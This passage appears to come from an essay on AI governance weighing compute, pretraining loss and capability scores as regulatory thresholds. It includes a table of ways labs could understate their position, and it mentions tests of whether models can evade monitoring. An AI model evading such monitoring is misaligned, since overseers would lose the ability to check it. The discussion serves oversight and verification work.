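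*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capability is also getting harder to measure as models improve. An index can't distinguish between models that solve nearly all of its tasks, so somebody has to keep writing harder ones.

### Which figure to certify

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
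| When it is known | Estimated before training, totalled afterwards | Forecast from smaller runs, measured after pretraining | After reinforcement learning and testing |
| How a lab could lower its apparent position | Leave out jobs or use a narrow definition | Alter late pretraining or the objective, or submit an old checkpoint | Restrict attempts, tools or thinking time |
| What the verifier needs | Logs, checkpoints and chip records | The base model and a secret text | The finished model and private tests |
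| What it misses | Efficiency | Reinforcement learning and use of output tokens | Abilities outside the tests |

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining these measures seems sounder than setting a limit on any one of them, because a lab that made its loss look worse would still have to explain a high capability score.

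None of these scores would do everything a compute figure does. Only planned compute can trigger a duty before training begins, as it does under the EU's AI Act. Scores also provide little information about research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who prefers caps on compute, replied to Davidmanheim that labs under a limit on model capability would keep finding better algorithms and could move quickly once the limit was lifted.

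Some promises don't concern a model's abilities. At the end of November, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. To confirm the delay, an outsider would need to see what the company's chips were doing.
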